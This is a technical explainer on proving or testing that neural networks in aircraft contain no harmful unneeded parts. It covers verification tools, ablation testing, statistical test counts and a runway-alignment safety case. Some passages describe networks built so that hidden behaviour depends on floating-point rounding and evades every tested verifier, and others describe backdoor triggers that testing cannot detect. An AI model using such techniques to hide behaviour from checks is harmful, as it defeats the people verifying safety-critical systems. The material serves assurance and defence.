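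One remedy is to keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Because x₁ is never negative here, both a and b equal x₁, and the difference cancels. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, explain that this approach is exact for units that are always on or always off. It approximates only the unstable ones, which are on for some inputs in the range and off for others. If the sum z inside a unit ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the unit's output lies between two straight lines:

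αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, but some values give tighter bounds than others. If x₁ ranges from −1 to 1 in the example with a and b, choosing α = 0 or α = 1 gives an upper bound of 0.5 for a − b − 0.5, which is too high to show that the third unit stays off. With α = 0.5 the bound is 0, which is just low enough. Good verifiers therefore search for the best α for each unit.

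There is also a rough way to bound the influence of a part that does switch on. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses the fact that a layer cannot multiply the distance between two sets of inputs by more than a fixed factor, the operator norm of its weights. The ReLU never increases the distance. If switching off S changes the sums in the next layer by at most 0.01, and the two layers after that have factors of 3 and 2, the output changes by at most 0.01 × 3 × 2 = 0.06. The bound holds for every input, but in a deep network the product of the factors can easily become too large to be useful.

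### Exact methods

Exact methods divide the problem into cases, each of which fixes every unstable unit as either on or off. Within a case, the rest of the calculation is only multiplication and addition, so a standard technique called linear programming can find the largest and smallest possible results.

In the worked network, the ReLU never changes h₁ on D and h₃ is always off, so only h₂ is unstable. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₂; otherwise y = x₁ + x₂. Both are between 0 and 2, so y is never negative. Interval bounds alone cannot prove this, because they allow h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at the same time, which gives a lower bound of −1.

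Mixed-integer programming leaves the choice of cases to a general-purpose solver. Each unstable unit gets a switch d, which must be 0 or 1, and its output h must satisfy four conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ud, h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

If d is 0, the first and third conditions force h to be 0. If d is 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. To test a claim of bounded influence, the team describes two copies of the network this way, one with S on and one with S off, gives them the same inputs, and uses the solver to find the largest difference between their outputs. Teams use a similar comparison to check a pruned network.

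The number of cases can double with every unstable unit, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most leading verifiers avoid checking every case by using branch and bound, which calculates quick bounds first and divides the problem only where they are too loose. Dividing the input range can also help. In the example with a and b, intervals fail for x₁ between 0 and 1, but succeed if the verifier treats 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 separately. Halving every input's range gives only four pieces when there are two inputs, but far too many when the input is a colour picture with 150,528 numbers.

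### Why no method is always fast

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) notes that exact verification is NP-complete, a result it credits to Katz and colleagues (2017). A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Here, a solution is an input for which S changes the output, and it can be checked by running the network with S on and off. The problem is NP-complete because every other problem in NP can also be translated into it, including some for which no one has found an always-fast method after decades of work.

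One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause might be "p is true, or q is false, or r is true". A small network can represent the problem, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 otherwise. The sum of such units, one per clause, is the number of failed clauses, F.

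The network also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1. It calculates ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input, which is the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1, and adds the distances to get B. If there are c clauses, the final unit is

S = ReLU(0.5 − F − cB)

If some combination of values satisfies every clause, F and B are both 0 at that combination, and S outputs 0.5. If no combination does, F is at least 1 wherever the inputs are all 0 or 1. Moving the inputs away from those values can reduce F by at most cB, so F + cB is at least 1 everywhere and S never switches on. Proving that S has no influence therefore means proving that the clauses have no solution, which for 100 variables means ruling out about 10³⁰ combinations.

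This describes the worst case, and many networks are much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 13 tools solved all 100 networks that represented 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables.

### What current tools can prove

The competition took place in July 2026. Its main track had 3,373 problems, and the organisers limited the time for each one, typically to a few minutes or less. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164. It proved 1,982 claims and disproved 1,182 by finding a counterexample. Most of the problems concern robustness to small changes or limits on the output, not the influence of a part, so the results are only a guide to what an innocuity argument could use:

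| Problem set | Weights and biases | Inputs | What varies | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for small controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state within set bounds | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | Position, heading and two scene variables | 60 of 60 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Sensor readings | 62 of 62 |
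| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | One pixel, several or all, by small amounts | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one picture | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to one picture | 123 of 200 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool solved every VGGNet16 problem, but left 77 problems unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU networks, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had already removed the ones that a simple method could solve. The number of unstable units matters more, and it depends on D as well as on the network. Another problem set contains networks rewritten to have more unstable units, which compute the same functions as the originals but are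 harder to verify.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this does not always help enough. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers trained this way, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of them.

For a network with a few numerical inputs, a team can reasonably plan to prove that a part has no influence, or only bounded influence, on the output over the whole operating range. The VGGNet16 results suggest that the runway network's 23 million weights do not in themselves rule out a proof. However, those results cover only small changes to particular pictures, so they do not support a claim about every picture a camera might take.

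The claim also has to be written in a format the tools accept. The competition's older specification format, VNN-LIB 1.0, could refer to only one network at a time and, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, could not refer to hidden units. The team could avoid both limits by adding outputs to the network, such as the value of h₃ or the difference between f(x) and f₀(x). Version 2.0, released in 2026, can describe several networks at once, and every problem set in the competition's main track already uses it.

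### Arithmetic on the aircraft

Because of rounding, the program on the aircraft is not quite the network in the proof, and Szász and colleagues show that the difference can be large if somebody designs the network to exploit it. Suppose a supplier replaces h₃ with

S = ReLU(1 − ((2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴))

In exact arithmetic, the inner brackets give 1 and S is always 0, so a verifier would correctly prove that S has no influence. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sum rounds to 2²⁴, so the brackets give 0 and S outputs 1. In the worked network, this would add 4 to y for every input.

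Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision of the numbers or the order of the additions, and every verifier they tested failed to detect it. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the aircraft would still run a different calculation. The risk is greatest for networks from a supplier that the team doesn't fully trust. In an honestly built network, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with a margin like the 0.5 in the original h₃.

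The team can narrow the gap by fixing the precision and the order of operations on the aircraft and using a verifier that models both. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, whose representable numbers are evenly spaced, because its rounding errors are easier to bound. The team can also verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a collection of self-contained C programs for testing whether software verifiers can do this, and notes that earlier attempts had mixed results.

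Rounding also makes some counterexamples hard to judge. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ran each proposed counterexample on a fixed version of the software. If the output missed the stated limit by 0.0001 or less, they neither penalised the tool nor treated the counterexample as proof that other tools were wrong. They acknowledge that the verdict in such cases can depend on numerical details. An applicant would do better to prove a claim with a margin much larger than 0.0001.

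### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is also a program, so it may contain mistakes. Tobler and colleagues found serious ones in a robustness certifier by Leino and colleagues. For each pair of classes, the certifier calculates a number L that should limit how fast the gap between their scores can change as the input changes. It certifies a picture if the top class leads every other class by more than L times the size of the permitted change. For example, if L is 2 and the permitted change is 0.1, the lead must be more than 0.2.

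A bug in the certifier made L far too small for some networks. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network to read handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This doesn't change what the network calculates, but it triggered the bug, and the certifier reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test pictures were both correctly classified and robust. Tobler and colleagues found permitted changes that altered the network's answer for 8,682 of the certified pictures.

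A second bug made the certifier accept any output in which all the scores were equal, and rounding errors could make it calculate L as zero. Even without bugs, its method of estimating L does not guarantee an upper limit. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with tools for proving that code meets its specification. The replacement uses exact fractions to avoid rounding in its own calculations, though they acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain.

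Competition results can reveal unsound tools, but they miss some errors. A tool that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers can check it by running the network. A tool that reports a property as proved gets full marks unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's results may be correct, but it came tenth overall and received ten penalties on other problems. The people who chose the transformer problems had also removed those with easily found counterexamples, which makes a false report of a proof harder to catch.

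α,β-CROWN itself received one penalty, on a set of problems designed to hide counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received none in the main track. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. An authority would presumably want more than a clean competition record before relying on either tool for a level A product.

The applicant should also check what "verified" means in a tool's output. SobolBox, for example, sometimes reports that a property is true after searching many inputs for a violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

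A verifier could instead produce a proof that a simpler program can check. For h₃, the proof is short: x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, so x₁ + x₂ − 2.5 ≤ −0.5. For a larger network, the proof would list every case and the inequalities that settle each one. The authority would then need to trust only the checker, which could be small enough to examine thoroughly. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. Until then, a team can at least use two independently written verifiers and try both on problems with known answers.

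### Choosing D

The proof covers only inputs in D. When the inputs are a few sensor readings, the team can usually take D from the operating conditions and the limits of the sensors. If D is too narrow, the proof may not cover inputs that the aircraft encounters. If D is too wide, the claim may fail because of inputs that cannot occur.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ can each reach 1.3, but physics prevents their sum from exceeding 2.2. If D includes every combination up to 1.3, the sum can reach 2.6 and h₃ can add 0.4 to the output. Adding the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.2 to D makes h₃ zero again. The team would then need evidence that the condition holds, and a plan for when a faulty sensor reports values that violate it. The team could put a filter in front of the network to reject inputs outside D.

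Nobody has an exact definition of the pictures a network will receive. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, researchers usually approximate D by small regions around the pictures in the training data. These regions can be extremely small. One set of competition problems includes camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre, which an aircraft rolling at 50 metres a second covers in a fifth of a microsecond.

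For the competition's taxiing problems, the researchers instead connected the controller to a second network that generates a runway picture from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other variations in the scene. The verifier then works with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels and can cover a wide range of positions in one proof. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, so if the generator never draws a dog or a patch of snow, the proof does not show how the controller would respond to one.

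## Testing for influence when no proof is available

When a network is too large for a verifier, or nobody can define its input range, a team can switch off the unneeded part and measure how much the output changes. Engineers call this ablation. It only requires running the network twice on each input, so it works even for the runway network with its 23 million weights. But the result covers only the inputs the team tried, so a part that passes thousands of tests can still be dangerous.

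### How to run an ablation test

The team chooses the part to test, a value to replace its output, a set of test inputs, and a measure of change. It then runs the intact and altered networks on these inputs and compares the results.

Ablation can be applied to a unit, a layer or a head, but the team has to be able to identify the part. It is of little use for a learned behaviour that has no location of its own, such as the response to fur in a unit that also detects the edge of the runway.

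The replacement value determines what the test measures:

| Replacement | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Zero | The effect of deleting the part |
| The part's average output | The effect of the part's variation from one input to another |
| The part's output for a different input | The effect of what the part detects in the present input |

Suppose a unit always outputs between 4.9 and 5.1, and the next layer doubles this number and subtracts 10, so the result is always within 0.2 of zero. If the team replaces the unit's output with zero, the result drops to −10, which makes the unit look very influential. If the team replaces it with the average, 5, the result changes by at most 0.2. The second figure is a better guide to how much the unit's response to the runway matters, because the unit never outputs zero in operation.

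Replacing a unit's output with its average can also hide its influence. If a unit adds 0.4 degrees to the angle for every picture, this replacement changes nothing, whereas replacing the output with zero changes the angle by the full 0.4 degrees. The team should therefore try at least these two replacements and investigate if the results differ.

For the test inputs, the team can follow the rules that Paul and colleagues set for verifying the final network. They keep the verification data separate from the development data, because developers who know the verification data may produce a network that does well only on those data. They also require the aircraft to process its pictures exactly as the testers did, and they check the network after training and pruning and again on the target computer or a suitable substitute. Repeating an ablation test on the target computer requires a modified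 program, so the team would have to confirm that the modification switches off the intended part and changes nothing else.

Paul and colleagues point out that, without further information, it is usually impossible to tell whether the output for an unseen input is correct. Unlike an accuracy test, an ablation test does not need the correct angle, so the team can use any number of unlabelled pictures.

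The average change is a poor measure of influence. Suppose switching off a part changes the angle by 1 degree in 10 pictures out of 10,000 and has no effect on the rest. The average change is 0.001 degrees, although the change in those 10 pictures exceeds a tolerance of half a degree. The team should report the largest change and the number of pictures in which the change exceeds the tolerance. It should also check whether those pictures are consecutive, since an error that lasts for several seconds can steer an aircraft much further off course than an error in a single picture.

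### Parts that are almost always inactive

Take the small network from the discussion of proofs, whose two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose output lies between 0 and 2. Suppose it also contains an unneeded unit

S = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9)

and adds 30S to its output. When both inputs are 1, S is 0.1, and the output rises from 2 to 5.

S is active only if the inputs add up to more than 1.9. On a graph of the two inputs, these points form a triangle in one corner of the square, with two sides of length 0.1 and an area of 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.005. A random test therefore has a 0.5% chance of activating S. The chance that 500 random tests all miss the triangle is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%.

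Tests that do activate S will probably underestimate the largest change it can cause. To see a change of more than 2.5, the team needs a test in a much smaller triangle at the tip of the corner, and 500 random tests have only a 7% chance of including one. In half of all such test runs, the largest observed change would be below about 1.4, less than half of the true maximum.

The problem quickly gets worse with more inputs. If S added up five inputs instead of two and switched on 0.1 below their maximum total, it would be active for about one random input in 12 million but could still change the output by 3.

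Data from real operations may be no better than random tests. Suppose x₁ is the aircraft's speed and x₂ is the crosswind, each as a fraction of its permitted maximum. If pilots avoid landing fast in a strong crosswind, a million recorded landings might never activate S. The first aircraft that has to make such a landing would get the wrong output in conditions that leave little room for error. Cofer similarly warns in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that inputs a network did not encounter in training can activate it in new ways and lead to dangerous outputs.

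The team can improve its chances by choosing inputs deliberately. Testing the four corners of the square would include S's worst case, because both of its weights are positive, so it peaks where both inputs are highest. Testing corners is less reliable for units deeper in a network, which may peak anywhere, and a picture with 150,528 numbers has far too many corners to test.

The team can also force the part on. Interval bounds show that S can never exceed 0.1 for inputs between 0 and 1. If the team sets S to 0.1, the first test will show a change of 3, even though nobody knows which inputs activate S. If the output stays within acceptable limits when the team forces S to its maximum and to several lower values, that is evidence that S is harmless whatever activates it. However, the bounds for a unit in a deep network may be so loose that the test forces it to a value it could never reach,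 and a failure at that value would not show that the part could harm the aircraft.

### Parts that can replace each other

Ablating parts one at a time can miss their combined influence, just as proving claims about them one at a time can. Suppose a network answers "yes" when a + b is at least 0.5, and two of its units output a = 1 and b = 1. Removing either unit alone leaves the answer at "yes", but removing both changes it to "no".

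Testing every combination is rarely possible. A network with 300 units has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. The team can at least test each part it has listed as unneeded individually, and also switch them all off at once. It needs both tests because unneeded parts can also cancel each other out. If one part adds 0.4 degrees to the angle and another subtracts 0.4 degrees, switching off both changes nothing, but an input that activates only one of them would produce an error of 0.4 degrees.

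Redundancy also makes ablation a poor way to compile the list. If the network has two copies of a unit that detects the runway edge, each copy looks unneeded as long as the other is working.

#### Compensation in language models

When one part of a network is missing, other parts sometimes change their behaviour. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports experiments on this in language models, which process text through a series of layers, including attention layers that pass information between words. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output for other texts, then measured how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the most likely next word. They found that another layer compensated for the one whose output was replaced.

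Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the score and a later layer adds 1, for a total of 3. If turning off the attention layer raises the later layer's contribution to 2.5, the score falls by only 0.5. A tester who looks only at the final score would conclude that the attention layer contributes 0.5 instead of 2.

The effect occurred even in models trained without dropout, a method that rewards a network for having a substitute for each unit. *The Hydra Effect* also found that ablating a layer usually affected only a few later layers, and that some late layers regularly lowered the score of the most likely word.

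Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, switched off individual attention heads, the parallel components of an attention layer (unrelated to the output heads of the runway network). Earlier studies had used narrow sets of examples, but Rushing and Nanda used the full range of the models' training text and found compensation in several families and sizes of model. The compensation generally did not fully restore the head's direct contribution, but it varied widely between texts and sometimes exceeded that contribution. In the example above, overcompensation might raise the score to 3.2, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the attention layer had been lowering it.

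Part of the compensation came from LayerNorm, a step that rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. In a simplified version, the network divides each number by the square root of the sum of their squares, so the list 3, 4 becomes 0.6, 0.8. If the team removes the 3 by replacing it with 0, the list 0, 4 becomes 0, 1. The second number rises from 0.8 to 1, although no part of the network learned to act as a substitute. An image network that rescales its numbers in this way could show the same effect. Many image networks instead use a scale that stays fixed after training, which cannot compensate for a missing part.

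Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the effect to small sets of units that perform what they call Anti-Erasure. The name suggests that these units partly cancel a head's contribution and stop when the head is missing. If a head adds 2 to a score and such a unit subtracts 1, removing the head lowers the score by only 1. It is unclear why models compensate at all. Rushing and Nanda tentatively propose that each layer refines the model's current prediction, so later layers can correct some of the damage.

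If other parts fully compensated for a missing part on every input, the team could safely delete it. But the amount of compensation varies, so a good result on the test inputs may not hold for others. Compensation for a missing part is also weak evidence that the other parts would compensate for a faulty one. Later layers may compensate when an attention layer contributes nothing, but not when it contributes 20 instead of 2. Forcing the part's output to extreme values tests this more directly than switching the part off.

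### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

Someone can build a network that behaves normally except when its input contains a specific trigger, and can make this behaviour infeasible to detect by testing. Even if the trigger is rare in ordinary operation, it can still cause harm, because a person who knows it can present it on purpose.

An applicant therefore has to rely on knowing where the network came from, who could alter it, and what data the developers used. Paul and colleagues' argument for Intent requires that the development data contain no malicious or incorrect samples. A team can establish this much more easily for a network it trained from scratch on its own pictures than for one it bought. If nobody can document a bought network's history, good ablation results should not persuade an authority that the network has no hidden triggers.

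### What a run without failures proves

Suppose each test has the same probability p of failing. For an ablation test, a failure could be a change in the angle above the tolerance. The chance that n independent tests all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability of seeing no failures in n tests is 0.05, the failure rate p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A team that sees no failures in n tests can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. If the rate were any higher, at least 95% of runs of n tests would include a failure. Unit S is active in 0.5% of random tests, so the team needs about 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 tests to have a 95% chance of activating it at least once.

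After 300,000 clean tests, the team could claim with 95% confidence that switching off the part changes the angle by more than the tolerance in fewer than one picture in 100,000. This limit comes from the formula 3/n, where n is the number of tests. For 99% confidence, the formula is 4.6/n, so the team needs about 460,000 clean tests to claim the same limit. If one test fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n. If the team then retrains the network to correct the failure, it has to start counting again because the network has changed.

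Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an impractical amount of testing. Weyrich (2022), in *Hey KITT can I trust you*, quotes an estimate that an autonomous car would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatal accident to match the US accident rate. The formula gives the same distance for a rate of 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure condition on a large aircraft is one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years to fly that long.

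The formula also requires independent tests. Suppose a team has 10,200 pictures from 17 landings, taken 20 times a second for 30 seconds each, and sees no failures. If every picture counts as an independent test, the failure rate is below about 0.03% per picture. But pictures from the same landing show the same runway in the same light, so the team has closer to 17 independent tests than 10,200. With 17 tests, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 16% on the failure rate per landing.

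The tests also have to represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. Paul and colleagues write that engineers do not yet know how to test efficiently whether a dataset represents a complex operating environment, or how to state a failure probability for a neural network as they do for a conventional sensor. The 3/n formula gives such a probability only if the team can show that its test inputs resemble a random sample of future inputs.

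### Searching where there are no data

A team can get more from a limited number of tests by concentrating on conditions that the development data do not cover. Späth and Daw (2024) proposed such a method in *Towards Detecting Unintended Behaviors in Machine Learning Algorithms*. According to Paul and colleagues, it looks for potential unintended behaviour by analysing unseen points within the foreseeable operating conditions, which are inputs that the aircraft could encounter but that the development data do not include.

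The small network shows why this could help. Suppose we divide its square of possible inputs into 100 smaller squares with sides of 0.1, and the development data include no points from the corner square, where both inputs exceed 0.9. S is active in half of that square. Ten random tests in that square would all miss S with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, compared with 8% for 500 tests spread over the whole range.

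The team would still have to recognise unintended behaviour. If the team already suspects S, it can run the network with S on and off. Otherwise, it could look for outputs that differ sharply from those at nearby points where it has data. In the corner, the output climbs by up to 3 over a very short distance, which should prompt an investigation. An unneeded response that changes gradually would be harder to notice.

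The number of regions also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten gives 100 regions for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. For pictures, the team would have to divide up the described operating conditions instead of individual pixels, so the search would have the same gaps as the list of learned behaviours.

Paul and colleagues mention the method as related work and let developers choose how to support each premise of their argument. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, a later paper by Späth, Varchev and others, covers the argument that an applicant builds from the evidence. It uses defeaters to identify doubts, including doubts that a search for unintended behaviour might leave open.

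### Testing every input

Testing is enough if the network can receive only a finite set of inputs and the team tests all of them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for simplified versions of an aircraft collision avoidance system. The specification is a table that gives the correct advice for each combination of input values, such as the other aircraft's distance and direction. They trained networks to reproduce the table, compared every answer with it, and, for each input a network got wrong, stored the correct answer in a second, smaller table. At runtime, the system uses the stored answer if there is one and the network's answer otherwise.

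Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units best balanced size and accuracy. They gave the correct advice for at least 97% of the entries, and the small table corrected the rest. The complete system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than 10 times smaller for vertical ones.

This kind of test avoids the problems with ablation. Any unneeded behaviour that changes the advice for a tested input shows up as an error, so the team does not need to know which part caused the error or whether another part can replace that part. It also doesn't matter how often an error occurs in ordinary operation, because the system corrects every error.

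However, the guarantee covers only the points in the table. An earlier study of the same design used formal tools to check whole regions between the points, but with fixed speeds and other restrictions. Christensen and colleagues covered more situations, but tested only individual points. When an aircraft's position falls between two points, the guarantee applies only if the system rounds it to one of them, and the safety assessment then has to allow for the rounding. The full specifications of the collision avoidance systems also have up to 10,000 times as many states as the simplified tables.

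### What tests can support at each assurance level

Safety assessments for large aircraft typically limit how often each kind of failure condition may occur. The formula shows how many hours without a failure it would take to demonstrate each limit with 95% confidence:

| Level | Typical limit per flight hour | Hours without a failure | Time for one system running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
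| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 125 days |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

These limits apply to the failure condition as a whole. If other equipment can catch the network's errors, the network may not need to be so reliable. But an applicant cannot substitute a large number of test hours for the development activities that the assurance level requires.

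At level D, tests can provide most of the evidence about unneeded behaviour. A team can realistically collect 3,000 hours of representative data, though some of it may have to come from sources other than flights. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* notes that flight tests are sometimes not feasible before certification. The team can also run ablation tests, force suspicious parts to extreme values, and search conditions that its data do not cover. An undetected influence at this level should have only minor consequences.

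Level C needs 100 times as many hours, which usually requires simulation. If 1,000 computers each simulate landings ten times faster than real time, they complete 300,000 hours in 30 hours. The applicant then has to justify using the simulator as well as the network. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown neural networks to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for selected applications, such as reading runway signs, but they consider standard verification methods insufficient above that level.

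At levels B and A, statistical tests can support an innocuity argument but are not enough on their own. The same computers would take 125 days to finish the 30 million hours for level B and 34 years to finish the 3 billion for level A. Faster computers would shorten the tests, but the tests would still miss failures in conditions that the simulator omits, however long they ran. If such conditions occur in one flight hour in a million and the network always fails in them, the failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is ten times the limit for level B and 1,000 times the limit for level A. An applicant at these levels would need to test every possible input, prove a bound on the influence of the unneeded parts, or show that the rest of the aircraft can tolerate a wrong output.

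There is no agreed rule for how much test evidence is enough at each criticality level. Agogino and colleagues list the kinds of evidence that a learned component needs, but expressly leave open how much is sufficient. The applicant therefore has to agree the number of tests, the tolerance and the confidence level with the authority, preferably before running the tests, because a team that chooses the tolerance after seeing the results can make almost any part look harmless.

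## Arguing from failure conditions when parts cannot be separated

When engineers cannot tell which parts of a network the requirements call for, they can argue about the behaviour of the whole component instead. They list every way the component could contribute to an accident and show that a requirement guards against each one. If the list is complete and the safeguards work, no part of the component, required or not, can have an unacceptable impact. A team from GE Aerospace and related companies developed this argument for the FAA between 2023 and 2026. It applies to networks of any size, but nobody can prove that the list is complete for a network that processes images of the outside world.

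### The two premises

Paul, Prince and colleagues published the first version of this argument in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023). They wanted to argue from unneeded parts, as the wording of Innocuity suggests, but found it too hard to say what the parts of a network are. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) describes the same difficulty in tracing a network's inner layers to requirements.

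The argument covers a component that consists of a trained network and an input filter, which keeps out inputs unlike the training data. In the 2026 version, the claim that this component has Innocuity rests on two premises:

1. The component's safety assessment identifies every potential failure condition of the component.
2. Requirements mitigate every failure condition on that list. They may apply to the component or to the equipment that receives its output.

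Paul and colleagues then conclude "by contradiction" that no part of the component can lead to an unacceptable impact. In full, the argument begins by assuming that some unneeded part does have an unacceptable impact. The component must then behave in a way that contributes to that impact, and any such behaviour counts as a failure condition. That failure condition is on the list (first premise), and a requirement mitigates it (second premise). If the aircraft meets that requirement, the impact is not unacceptable, which contradicts the assumption.

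The last step also assumes that the aircraft actually meets the requirements, which neither premise establishes. Paul and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that Innocuity follows from their premises only if the component also has Correctness. They called the approach "an ad-hoc solution", but argued that a product needs all three properties anyway, so nobody has to show each one independently.

The 2026 version also relies on other equipment. For the Innocuity claim, the team considers it enough to show that suitable requirements on that equipment exist, and assumes that somebody separately verifies that the equipment meets them. This division of labour is reasonable, but the requirements give no protection unless the equipment meets them, so an authority should treat the Innocuity claim as provisional until it has seen verification both that suitable requirements exist and that the equipment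 meets them.

### What changed between the versions

In 2023 the second premise allowed only requirements on the component itself. The team's example was a level D battery monitor, and a 2024 conference paper also used a level D product. Paul and colleagues later judged this work limited in scope, because the consequences of failure were minor and the operating conditions fairly simple.

For the final phase they scored four candidate systems against weighted criteria and chose runway alignment, which stood out because its model was complex, a network already existed, and the work could be published. Safety criticality had a weight of only 1, compared with 9 for the most important criteria, and the maturity of existing verification evidence had a weight of 0. The case therefore tests how the argument is built, but it does not show that anyone could gather enough evidence to satisfy the premises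 at level A.

The new case exposed a gap in the second premise. A network can give a wrong answer for an ordinary picture that was not in its training data. Developers expect this to happen occasionally, so they might not call it a failure, but on a runway it could contribute to a catastrophe. The component has only the information it learned in training, so it cannot recognise the error, and no requirement on the component could reliably catch it.

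In response, the team now counts any network behaviour that can lead to a higher-level failure condition as a failure condition itself, even if developers would consider that behaviour normal for a network. It also accepts mitigation by downstream equipment, which in the runway system compares the outputs of three perception units. The team also added a rule that the aircraft must process its pictures exactly as the developers and testers did.

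### The runway-alignment network

The network uses a picture to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline and the angle between its nose and that line. The flight management system uses these estimates to steer the aircraft along the runway after touchdown.

The GE team used a published, already trained network and a public dataset from Stanford. The pictures come from a flight simulator and show the view from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B as it moves along a single runway at Grant County International Airport. The dataset has 179,327 pictures for training and 26,396 for testing, divided almost equally between morning, afternoon, overcast and night.

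Software reduces each picture to 128 values before passing it to the network. It first crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the picture to greyscale and resizes it to 128 by 256 points. It then divides the picture into 128 boxes of 16 by 16 points and replaces each box with the average of its 16 brightest points. Finally, it shifts all 128 values so that their average is 0.5.

Paul and colleagues describe four layers with 128, 16, 8 and 8 units, followed by the two outputs. The first layer is presumably the input, since the picture has 128 values by then. In that case the network has 32 hidden units and

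(128 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 8 + 8) + (8 × 8 + 8) + (8 × 2 + 2) = 2,290

weights and biases. If the first layer is an additional hidden layer, the total is 18,802. Both figures are tiny compared with the 23 million weights of the repurposed photograph classifier in the earlier examples.

### From lost steering to a wrong output

The team began with a functional hazard assessment, which examines each function of a system and asks what happens if the function is lost or gives a wrong result that nobody detects. For each failure, engineers record the flight phase, the effect on the aircraft, crew and occupants, the severity, and the minimum assurance level. The team then carried the analysis down to the network:

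| Level | No output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole alignment system | AARA-FC-01: loss of lateral steering | AARA-FC-02: incorrect lateral steering |
| Runway perception | RPS-FC-01: loss of correction data from all units | RPS-FC-02: hazardously misleading correction |
| Network and filter | ANN-FC-1.2: the filter rejects an unfamiliar input, so the network produces nothing | ANN-FC-1.1: a disturbance missing from the training data makes the network produce incorrect values |

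The assessment rates all four conditions in the upper two rows as catastrophic. The filter can turn a dangerous wrong output into a missing one, but losing the output of every unit at once is just as dangerous.

To mitigate ANN-FC-1.1, the team wrote the derived requirement for artificially varied training pictures. This is a sensible instruction to developers but a weak safeguard, because it covers only known, non-adversarial variations and constrains the data rather than the network's behaviour. Developers could meet it in full and still produce a network that fails when the camera tilts slightly. Paul and colleagues call the requirement notional and leave its quality outside the scope of their work.

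The published requirements cover ANN-FC-1.2 less well. The downstream requirement applies when the three units disagree, but no published requirement covers the case where the filters have rejected the pictures from all three. A real applicant would have to add a requirement for that case before claiming that the second premise holds.

### Night pictures

The dataset came with five networks, one trained on each lighting condition and one trained on all four. Their losses on the test pictures were:

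| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
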